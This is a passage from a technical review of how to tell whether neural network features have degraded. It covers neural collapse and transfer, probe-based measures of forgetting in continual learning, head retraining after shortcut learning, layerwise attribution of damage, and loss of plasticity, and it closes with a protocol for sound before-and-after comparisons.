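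To test how much information remained, Yang and colleagues split each of the five clusters in two without using the original labels, then trained a linear probe on the resulting ten groups. The probe reached over 93% accuracy on the ten original classes of the test set, about the same as a ResNet-18 trained on all ten labels. If the features had collapsed completely, the probe could have reached at most 50%. A very low NC1 therefore shows that differences within classes are small, not that they are gone.

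### Transfer to new classes

Small differences can still be hard to use in a new task. Hui and colleagues saved networks at different points while training them on two broad groups, then fine-tuned them to recognise the individual classes within those groups. Networks that had collapsed further ended up less accurate. Because fine-tuning changed all the weights, this result shows that the more collapsed networks were worse starting points, but not how much information their features contained.

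Harun and colleagues trained networks on ImageNet-100 with a projector between the encoder and the head. They designed the projector to collapse and added a term to the training objective that kept the encoder's features spread out. They trained linear probes on both the encoder and the projector for eight other datasets.

| Network | Layer | NC1 | Error on ImageNet-100 | Average error on other datasets |
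|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG17 | Projector | 0.39 | 12.6% | 66.4% |
| VGG17 | Encoder | 2.18 | 15.5% | 41.9% |
| ResNet18 | Projector | 0.34 | 16.1% | 63.1% |
| ResNet18 | Encoder | 1.76 | 20.1% | 47.7% |
| ViT-Tiny | Projector | 2.75 | 32.0% | 63.5% |
| ViT-Tiny | Encoder | 5.77 | 33.9% | 52.6% |

In all three networks, the projector was more collapsed than the encoder, and it did better on the original task, ImageNet-100, but much worse on the others. Choosing a layer by its ImageNet-100 accuracy would therefore have meant choosing the wrong one for transfer. The projector was better at rejecting images from unfamiliar datasets, though. With a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, VGG17's projector wrongly accepted 65% of unfamiliar ones, compared with 88% for the encoder.

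The two layers differ in more than collapse, so a comparison within the encoder is useful. Replacing batch normalisation with group normalisation, another standard way of normalising activations, raised the VGG17 encoder's NC1 from 1.40 to 2.18. Error on ImageNet-100 barely changed, from 12.5% to 12.6%, but average error on the other datasets fell from 52.0% to 41.9%. The normalisation method might also affect transfer in ways other than through collapse. For ViT-Tiny, the complete method and an ordinary network had almost the same transfer error, at 52.6% and 52.7%.

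Galanti, György and Hutter (2021) argue in *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning* that collapse helps transfer. They report that it extends to new images and even new classes, which makes those classes easier to learn from a few examples. The review *Neural Collapse* (2022) points out that their theory requires many training classes and many images of each. Hui's networks had only two classes, so the results need not conflict.

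Yoo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Classifier Features Transfer to Downstream*, give a more specific condition. They analyse a network with one hidden layer after a single training step on two classes. Let $\beta$ be half the difference between the average images of the two classes, and let $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ be the average images of two new classes. The simplest term in their formula for how well the features separate the new classes is proportional to

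$$-(\beta^\top\mu_1)(\beta^\top\mu_2).$$

The term is positive if the new classes resemble different training classes, because the two factors then have opposite signs, and negative if both resemble the same one. For example, training on cats and trucks should help separate tigers from buses but not tigers from lions. Yoo and colleagues evaluated the full formula numerically and saw the same pattern. One training step is far from neural collapse, but in experiments with trained networks they also found that adding related training classes helped with new classes, while adding unrelated ones did not.

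The dataset used to measure collapse also matters. Li, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding and Improving Transfer Learning of Deep Models via Neural Collapse*, found that pretrained networks transferred better when their features were more collapsed on the new task's data. This is unsurprising, since a low NC1 on that data means the features already group the new classes. On the original training data, networks with more varied features transferred better, but only up to a point. Li and colleagues note that random features are also varied but do not generalise well.

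*Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) links learning from few examples to collapse (low variation within a class) only along the directions that matter for the decision. If cats and dogs differ in ear shape, for example, the features of cats should vary little along the ear-shape direction but may vary freely with lighting. RankMe cannot distinguish between these two kinds of variation.

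### The alterations compared

In the table, "same", "undefined" and exact values follow from the definitions. "Varies" means the result depends on the data, and "usually" means the result is typical but has exceptions. The linear probe column assumes no penalty on the weights, and the last two rows refer to accuracy on the classes used in training.

| Alteration | Information lost | Linear probe | k-NN probe | Q-Score | Prediction depth | RankMe | Intrinsic dimension (estimate) |
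|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate the final features | None | Same | Same | Varies | Same | Same | Same |
| Rescale them by an invertible linear map | None | Same | Varies | Varies | Varies | Varies | Varies |
| Add independent noise coordinates | None | Best possible accuracy same; usually lower with few labels | Usually falls | Varies | Varies | Usually rises | Usually rises |
| Delete a feature that is zero in every image used | About the absent class | Same | Same | Same | Same | Same | Same |
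| Insert copying layers, each with a probe | None | Same | Same | Same | Rises if they come before the answer settles; otherwise same | Same | Same |
| Shrink within-class directions by one factor | None | Same | Usually same or higher | Varies | Varies | Usually falls | Same if the nearest neighbours stay within the class |
| Collapse each of K classes to its own point, equally spaced | All differences within classes | 100% | 100% | Varies | Varies | K − 1 | Undefined |

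## Evidence on whether features have degraded

When further training lowers a network's accuracy, training a new head, or probe, on the frozen features can help show whether the features got worse or the old head no longer fits them. In studies of networks that learn tasks in sequence and networks that rely on shortcuts, a probe usually recovers most of the lost accuracy. But this recovery does not prove that a network kept what it had learned, because later tasks can teach it similar features. A network can also lose its ability to learn new tasks, which the probe does not measure.

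### Retraining a probe on an old task

Davari, Asadi and colleagues, in *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning*, define *representation forgetting* as the fall in a linear probe's accuracy on an old task after a network learns a new one. They measure it in four steps:

1. Train the network on task 1.
2. Freeze it, fit a linear probe to the training images of task 1, and measure the probe's accuracy on test images.
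3. Unfreeze the network and train it on task 2.
4. Freeze it again, fit a new probe to the same task 1 images, and measure its accuracy.

If training on task 2 only changes the order of the features, the old head may fail completely, but representation forgetting is zero.

In the two-task test described earlier, a ResNet learned five CIFAR-10 classes and then the other five, and the fresh probe lost much less accuracy than the network. Davari and colleagues also probed earlier blocks of the network and compared the results with *centred kernel alignment* (CKA) values from an earlier study with the same set-up. CKA measures how similar two sets of representations are on a scale from 0 to 1.

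| Block | Probe before task 2 | Probe after task 2 | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63.5% | 64.6% | 0.97 |
| 2 | 71.6% | 71.3% | 0.88 |
| 4 | 80.1% | 79.0% | 0.31 |
| 5 (last) | 85.8% | 80.1% | 0.22 |

In block 4, the representations changed a great deal by CKA, but the probe lost only one point. If $X$ and $Y$ hold the centred features before and after, then

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F},$$

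where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Rotating the features leaves CKA at 1, but stretching them does not. With two uncorrelated features of equal variance, making one ten times as large lowers CKA to 0.71, although no information is lost. CKA also cannot tell an improvement from a deterioration, since both change the features.

In a longer test, networks learned ten tasks of ten CIFAR-100 classes each. The table gives accuracy on the first task. Learning without Forgetting (LwF) penalises changes in the network's earlier outputs. Replay keeps some old images (here 20 per class) and mixes them into later training.

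| Training method | Network after task 1 | Network after task 10 | Fresh probe after task 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.2% | 20.8% | 64.8% |
| Ordinary, network four times as wide | 83.3% | 21.2% | 70.5% |
| LwF | 82.1% | 36.2% | 70.1% |
| Replay | 82.4% | 61.3% | 76.0% |

Extra width hardly improves the network's own accuracy, but it raises a fresh probe's accuracy by almost six points. Comparing methods by the old head alone can therefore hide a real difference in the features.

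### Forgetting relative to what the network learned

Davari and colleagues conclude that representations often forget little. Hess, Verwimp and colleagues dispute this in *Knowledge Accumulation in Continually Learned Representations and the Issue of Feature Forgetting*. They argue that a small drop in probe accuracy can still be most of what the network gained from a task, because a probe often does fairly well before the network has seen that task at all. They therefore measure *relative forgetting*:

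$$\text{relative forgetting} = \frac{\text{accuracy just after the task} - \text{accuracy later}}{\text{accuracy just after the task} - \text{accuracy just before it}}.$$

Suppose a fresh probe scores 70% on a task before the network trains on it, 85% just after and 72% later. Probe accuracy has fallen only 13 points, but that is 87% of the 15 points gained. The network's own head might go from 20% (chance with five classes) to 85% and then down to 27%, losing 58 points, or 89% of its gain.

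Hess and colleagues trained networks on 19 tasks of five classes each from MiniImageNet, a small version of ImageNet, and saw a similar pattern. Except for the first few tasks, relative forgetting was at least as high in the representation as at the output. Results were similar with k-NN probes instead of linear ones.

A second network was trained on the same sequence with one task left out, to find out why the first tasks seemed to be retained better. This network could not remember anything specific to the missing task. Just after training on the sixth task, the ordinary network's probe was 13.2 points more accurate on that task than the second network's. By the end of the sequence, the difference was 1.0 point (standard error 1.0). For the first task, the difference shrank from 23.4 points to 0.1. The apparent memory of the first task was therefore mostly knowledge that the network could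 also get from other tasks.

This matters for the results of Davari and colleagues, many of which concern the first task. Their fresh probes show that features useful for that task were present at the end of training, but not that those features had survived from the beginning. The difference is the main issue for someone asking whether further training erased what the network learned from a particular dataset, though it may not matter to an engineer who only needs the features to work.

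Forgetting also makes the features less useful for new tasks. Hess and colleagues saved a copy of the network after each task, joined the copies' representations into one long vector and trained a probe on it. This ensemble learns exactly as the ordinary network does but cannot forget. On a twentieth task that neither had trained on, the ensemble's probe accuracy ended 36.5 points above an untrained network's, compared with 24.9 points for the ordinary network. The ensemble still did better after they reduced its number of dimensions to make the comparison fairer.

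### Moved, hidden or lost

Filus and colleagues keep the old probe and use their linear map to translate the new features for it. Let $h_{\text{old}}$ and $h_{\text{new}}$ be an image's representations before and after further training. They fit a matrix $W$ and an offset $b$ on the old task's images to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert W h_{\text{new}} + b - h_{\text{old}}\rVert^2.$$

In ResNet-18s trained on two or ten tasks, this translation restored much of the old probe's accuracy. Accuracy recovered fully only with LwF in the two-task tests. With ordinary training, it recovered somewhat less as the network learned more tasks. A simple nonlinear translation did not do significantly better.

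A linear translation followed by a linear probe is itself a linear classifier of the new features, so the best linear probe trained directly on those features must do at least as well. The translation therefore cannot reveal class information that such a probe would miss, but unlike the probe, it can show which parts of the old representation are recoverable. To do this, Filus and colleagues use a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that rewrites each representation as a longer list of numbers, mostly zeros, whose entries tend to match recurring visual patterns.

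Many patterns that seemed to disappear after further training came back with the translation. For the others, Filus and colleagues trained linear classifiers to predict from the new features whether each pattern had been present. They counted a pattern as lost only if the classifier's F1 score, which combines precision with the share of true cases found, was exactly zero, and they found no such patterns. This test is very lenient, because if a pattern occurs in 10% of images, a classifier that always predicts "present" gets an F1 of 0.18 without using the features. The differences between methods are more informative. LwF and EWC, which penalises changes to important weights, kept the patterns easier to predict than ordinary training did.

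Other diagnostics can improve even when features have degraded. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) describes a case in which two tasks used the same features in conflicting ways. The accuracy of a newly trained probe fell by 16 points, but the features became larger and a measure of the capacity given to them rose.

### Why the head needs more old data than the features do

*Heads collapse, features stay* (Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann, 2025) distinguishes *shallow* forgetting, where a fresh linear probe recovers the lost accuracy, from *deep* forgetting, where it does not. The paper measures how many old images must be replayed to prevent each. In ResNets and vision transformers trained on three image datasets, replaying from a small store of old images prevented most deep forgetting. Preventing shallow forgetting required far more images, and the gap between the two closed only when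 the network could replay nearly all the old data. Networks pretrained on other images had almost no deep forgetting.

They explain this by neural collapse, in which the features of the few stored images contract towards their class averages. Many boundaries can then separate the stored images perfectly. The head learns one of them, but the unseen images of the same classes are more spread out, so some fall on the wrong side. A probe trained on all the old data can find a better boundary.

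Without replay, Lanzillotta and colleagues propose that old images come to resemble images the network has never seen. Their average features lie at right angles to the directions that separate the current classes. Training no longer maintains those features, while *weight decay*, which shrinks all weights slightly at each step, gradually erases them. In the theory, the separation between two old classes relative to the spread within them is proportional to

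$$\left(\frac{\beta}{v^{2n}} + 1\right)^{-1}, \qquad v = 1 - \eta\lambda,$$

where $n$ is the number of training steps since the features settled, $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\lambda$ is the weight decay and $\beta$ is the squared length of the current class averages, measured from their common centre. With $\eta = 0.01$, $\lambda = 0.0005$ and $\beta$ fixed at 1, the expression falls from 0.50 to 0.12 after 200,000 steps. Weight decay also limits $\beta$, which helps to preserve the old classes, so its overall effect can go either way.

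The theory assumes that training has converged, but it does explain how a newly trained probe could succeed soon after a new task and fail much later, even if the old head was equally useless both times.

### Retraining the head after a shortcut

Kirichenko and colleagues test whether a network that relies on a shortcut has also learned the core features. They freeze the network, discard its head and train a new linear one on a small set of images in which the shortcut does not predict the label. For Waterbirds, this set has equal numbers of each kind of bird on each background. To use more of the available data, they train ten heads on different balanced subsets and average the weights.

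The table gives accuracy on the worst group, such as waterbirds on land. The reference is group DRO, which trains the whole network and gives more weight to groups the network does badly on.

| Dataset | Ordinary network | New head | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% |
| CelebA (hair colour, correlated with gender) | 46.9% | 88.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI (relations between sentences, correlated with negation) | 65.9% | 74.7% | 77.7% |
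| CivilComments (toxic comments, correlated with mentions of identity) | 55.6% | 70.1% | 69.9% |

On three of the four datasets, training a new head on the old features worked about as well as retraining everything. On MultiNLI, it closed three quarters of the gap. Average accuracy fell on all four datasets, including by 3.9 points on Waterbirds, because the shortcut helps on most of the usual test data.

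A network can have core features even if the shortcut always predicted the label in training. A network trained on Waterbirds images with no mismatched backgrounds scored 38.4% on the worst group, but 94% when the test images showed the birds on plain grey. However, all the Waterbirds networks were pretrained on ImageNet, so they may have had good bird features before they saw the shortcut.

Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained small networks from scratch on images that joined an easy handwritten digit above to a harder picture below. When the digit always predicted the label, the networks got 0% accuracy on the worst group. A new head trained on balanced data still recovered the lower picture's class with high accuracy when that picture was another digit or an item of clothing, but did poorly when it was a car or truck from CIFAR-10. When the digit predicted the label in only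 99% of training images, the new head did almost as well as a network trained on the lower picture alone.

This affects the interpretation of similar experiments by Murali and colleagues, in which accuracy fell to chance when they blanked out the easy picture. They tested the network with its original head, so it can fail even if the other picture can still be identified from its features.

### Measuring each layer's share of the damage

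Tsoy and Konstantinov reach a less reassuring conclusion. Shallow layers, they find, mainly encode the shortcut, while deep layers mainly forget core features. Their method trains some parts of a network on clean data and others on skewed data. To measure how far the feature extractor has lost core features, for example, it works as follows:

1. Make a clean dataset in which the background is unrelated to the bird, and a skewed version in which it nearly always matches.
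2. Start two networks from the same weights.
3. At each training step, draw a batch of clean images and take the skewed versions of the same images.
4. Update all of network A on the skewed batch.
5. Update only the head of network B on the clean batch, and copy A's feature extractor into B.
6. After training, test both networks on clean images and compare them with a network trained entirely on clean data.

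B's head adapts to the extractor throughout training and gets as many updates as A's head. The only planned difference between the heads is whether their images contain the shortcut. Swapping "clean" and "skewed" gives a clean extractor with a skewed head.

For ResNet-18 on Waterbirds, with 127 of every 128 images given a matching background, the published averages imply these error rates on clean test images:

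| Extractor trained on | Head trained on | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | Clean images | 2.1% |
| Clean images | Skewed images | about 2.2% |
| Skewed images | Clean images | about 7.4% |
| Skewed images | Skewed images | 18.2% |

The shortcut adds 16.1 points of error in total. Tsoy and Konstantinov use two measures to explain this increase. *Core feature forgetting* is the error that the skewed extractor adds under a clean head, 7.4 − 2.1 = 5.3 points. *Spurious feature encoding* is the drop in error when a clean extractor replaces the skewed one under a skewed head, 18.2 − 2.2 = 16.0 points. The two quantities overlap, so they should not be added. With a clean extractor, the skewed head adds almost no error because the extractor passes on little background information.

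To divide the effects among layers, they split each network into six blocks and move the boundary between the clean and skewed parts one block at a time. These are the shares for the same ResNet-18:

| Block | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (head) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding of the shortcut | 6.7% | 11.7% | 18.9% | 27.2% | 35.4% | 0.4% |
| Forgetting of core features | 0.6% | 1.1% | 0.5% | 2.5% | 28.6% | 67.0% |

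Encoding is "shallow" only in the sense that it comes before forgetting. Its largest share is in the last block before the head, which accounts for about 60% of the encoding on CelebA in all four architectures. A vision transformer encoded most of the shortcut in its early blocks only when the shortcut was a small digit in the corner of a CIFAR-10 image.

The shares also depend on how the blocks interact. When Tsoy and Konstantinov trained just one block of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 images with the corner digit and the other blocks on clean images, no block caused more than about 5% of the damage, and the six results added up to only about 11%. A block's share therefore doesn't measure how much damage replacing that block would repair.

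### Whether the two findings conflict

The results largely agree, although they are described differently. In the fine-tuned networks with the most common shortcuts, the head accounted for 67–88% of what Tsoy and Konstantinov call forgetting. A linear head has no features of its own to forget, and its share is the error that disappears when it trains on clean images. This is close to what Kirichenko and colleagues measured by retraining the head.

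Kirichenko and colleagues write that the problem is in the weights given to the features, not the features themselves, but Tsoy and Konstantinov's results imply that 12–33% of the added error remains with a clean head. The remaining error can be large when the shortcut is strong. For a ResNet-18 trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 with the corner digit, a clean head would lower the error from 48% to about 18%, compared with 7% for a fully clean network.

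Some of the difference may come from the methods. Kirichenko and colleagues train the head after the extractor has stopped changing and report worst-group accuracy. Tsoy and Konstantinov train the head while the extractor is still changing and report average error on clean images. A head trained for longer on the finished features might recover more, so the remaining error does not directly measure missing information. But the joined pictures with CIFAR-10 cars and trucks show that core features can also be hard to recover with a head trained afterwards.

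Retraining the head is therefore a good first test and often a good repair. If it fails to restore accuracy, the extractor may need further training on images without the shortcut.

### Losing the ability to learn

A network can also become worse at learning new tasks, which researchers call *loss of plasticity*. This is different from forgetting. In Hess and colleagues' experiments, networks forgot most of what was specific to old tasks, but probe accuracy on each task, measured just after the network trained on it, still averaged 86%.

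In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained networks on a sequence of thousands of tasks, each of which was to distinguish two ImageNet classes. The tasks did not get harder. The networks reached up to 88% accuracy on early tasks, but by the 2,000th task their accuracy was close to or below that of a linear classifier.

They also trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, starting with five classes and adding five at a time while keeping all the old images. Because more classes make the problem harder, they compared the network at each stage with one trained from scratch on the same classes. The continually trained network was better at first, but fell behind after 40 classes and finished five points lower.

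As the network fell behind, more of its units became inactive for over 99% of images, and its representations used fewer directions. Dohare and colleagues count these directions using *stable rank*, which they define as the smallest number of singular values that together make up more than 99% of the sum of all singular values. For example, singular values of 3 and 1 give a stable rank of 2, while 200 and 1 give a stable rank of 1. Tsitsulin and colleagues use the same name for a different measure.

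*Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), an earlier paper from this line of work, reports the same two trends in networks trained on digit images with repeatedly shuffled pixels, and suggests that dead units are one cause of the problem. *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World* (2025) finds that dead or duplicate units become more common as training accuracy falls in four types of network, including a vision transformer, and describes these units as symptoms of the problem.

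### Cause or accompaniment

The best evidence for a causal role comes from *continual backpropagation*, which Dohare and colleagues designed to keep units in use. At each training step, it estimates each unit's usefulness from the size of its activation and its outgoing weights. About once every 200 steps in a layer of 512 units, it gives the least useful unit new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero, so that the new unit does not immediately change the network's output.

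The method kept nearly all units active and the rank high, and the CIFAR-100 network no longer fell behind the one trained from scratch. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, but it does not isolate the cause, because resetting units changes their activity, the rank and the size of the weights together. In the tests with pairs of ImageNet classes, simply penalising large weights also preserved the ability to learn.

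Later studies found cases in which the diagnostics did not match a model's ability to learn. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained language models with 5 million to 314 million parameters on repeated cycles of eight languages. After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese and recorded how quickly its loss fell. All the models eventually became slower to learn Vietnamese. Doubling the number of parameters delayed the start of this slowdown by a factor of about 1.8.

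A unit counted as dormant if its average activation was at most 1% of the average for its layer. Dormant units became more common in the models with 53 million and 106 million parameters, and made up more than 95% of one layer in the 53-million model. But in the 12-million-parameter model, which lost the most plasticity, their share did not rise after the fifth cycle, even though learning continued to get worse. The average size of the weights did not track learning reliably either. It rose in the 53-million model while learning was still improving, and fell in the 106-million model for 12 cycles after learning had begun to deteriorate.

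Effective rank has a similarly mixed record. In *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry* (2026), the methods that did best on sequences of simple video games generally kept a higher effective rank and fewer dormant units. *Load Balancing Neurons* (2026) found that effective rank ordered the methods on the pairs of ImageNet classes but not when adding CIFAR-100 classes, where the methods' curves crossed repeatedly and most differences between neighbouring methods were smaller than their standard errors. In the CIFAR-100 test, a method that resets dormant units finished with more of them than ordinary training did (62.3% against 50.0%).

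Learning can also slow without any change in the features. *SingularClip* (2026) describes networks whose outputs stay the same when all the weights grow by a factor $c$, as can happen with normalisation layers. The gradient, which determines the size of each update, then becomes $1/c$ as large. If the weights are ten times as large, a step of plain gradient descent changes them by a hundredth as much in relative terms. The normalised features, their effective rank and the accuracy of any probe all stay the same. *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2025) instead connects loss of plasticity to the curvature of the loss function.

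Low rank and inactive units often accompany loss of plasticity and may contribute to it, but neither is necessary for it. Testing whether a network can still learn requires training a copy on a new task and comparing that copy with a fresh network or an earlier checkpoint.

### Before-and-after comparisons with Q-Score and prediction depth

The papers that introduced Q-Score and prediction depth do not validate them for checking whether a network's features have degraded after fine-tuning, training on noisy labels, compression or *unlearning* (removing the influence of chosen training data).

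The closest evidence, from experiments described earlier, is discouraging. Training SimCLR to raise its Q-Scores made the score worse at predicting errors, and a white patch lowered prediction depth in a network that failed without the patch. Baldock and colleagues experimented with random labels but did not test whether the resulting features were worse than those of a network trained on correct labels.

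Unlearning can also raise prediction depth without changing any feature. Suppose a network has probes 0 to 5, with probe 5 at the softmax, and every probe from 1 onwards classifies an image as a cat. The image's prediction depth is then 1. If an engineer changes only the head, so that probe 5 classifies the image as a dog, probes 0 to 4 give the same outputs as before but the depth rises to 5. A limitation of Q-Score here is that it stays the same however badly the new head works.

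Compression can raise Q-Score by deleting information. In the earlier example of 100 numbers, one twice as large as each of the others, the score was 0.098. If compression sets the 99 smaller numbers to zero, the score rises to 0.99, even if the model needed them to tell lions from tigers.

The checkpoint test suggested earlier for Q-Score would also work for prediction depth. It should include networks whose features improved, networks whose features got worse and networks in which only the head changed. A useful measure would track the accuracy of a freshly trained probe in the first two cases and stay constant in the third.

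### Designing a sound comparison

The problems in these studies suggest how to test whether a change to a network has damaged its features.

1. **Use the same images and the same layer.** Choose the reference checkpoint, the layer and the test images in advance, and process the images identically. Otherwise a difference in effective rank or probe accuracy may come from the data or the layer's width.
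2. **Repeat the training with several random seeds.** Suppose the fresh probe's accuracy changes by −3, −1, −4, −2 and −2.5 points in five runs. The average is −2.5, with a 95% interval from about −3.9 to −1.1, which is reasonable evidence of a loss. The run with a change of −1 would not have been enough alone.
3. **Include a control.** Give another copy of the reference network the same amount of further training without the change under study. To find out whether a network still remembers a particular dataset, also train one that never saw it, as Hess and colleagues did.
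4. **Fit a fresh probe to each version.** Use the same labelled images and tune the penalty on the weights separately for each version, because a change of scale can make an old penalty too strong. If a linear probe gets worse, try a k-NN or small nonlinear probe to see whether the information is still there in another form.
5. **Test on data where suspected shortcuts fail.** Train and test the fresh probe on balanced images, and also measure the network's own accuracy on them.

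The combination of results then points to an explanation. "Balanced" in the table means that the shortcut does not predict the label.

| Network on usual images | Network on balanced images | Fresh probe on balanced images | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | Falls | Holds | The old head no longer fits the features |
| Holds | Falls | Holds | The head relies more on a shortcut |
| Holds | Falls | Falls | A shortcut hides damage to the core features |
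| Falls | Falls | Falls | The features have lost information or become harder to read |

Effective rank, intrinsic dimension, Q-Score and prediction depth can be recorded at the same time. If one of them changes while the fresh probe's accuracy holds steady on all tasks of interest, the change alone is not evidence of degradation. If the probe's accuracy falls, these measures may help show how the features changed.

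Establishing the cause requires an intervention. To test whether a shortcut caused the degradation, one can retrain from the same checkpoint on balanced data, or use Tsoy and Konstantinov's method to find which blocks need retraining. To test whether low rank caused it, one would have to raise the rank while holding weight size, the number of active units and other factors as constant as possible. If the rank recovers but the fresh probe's accuracy does not, low rank was probably not the cause.
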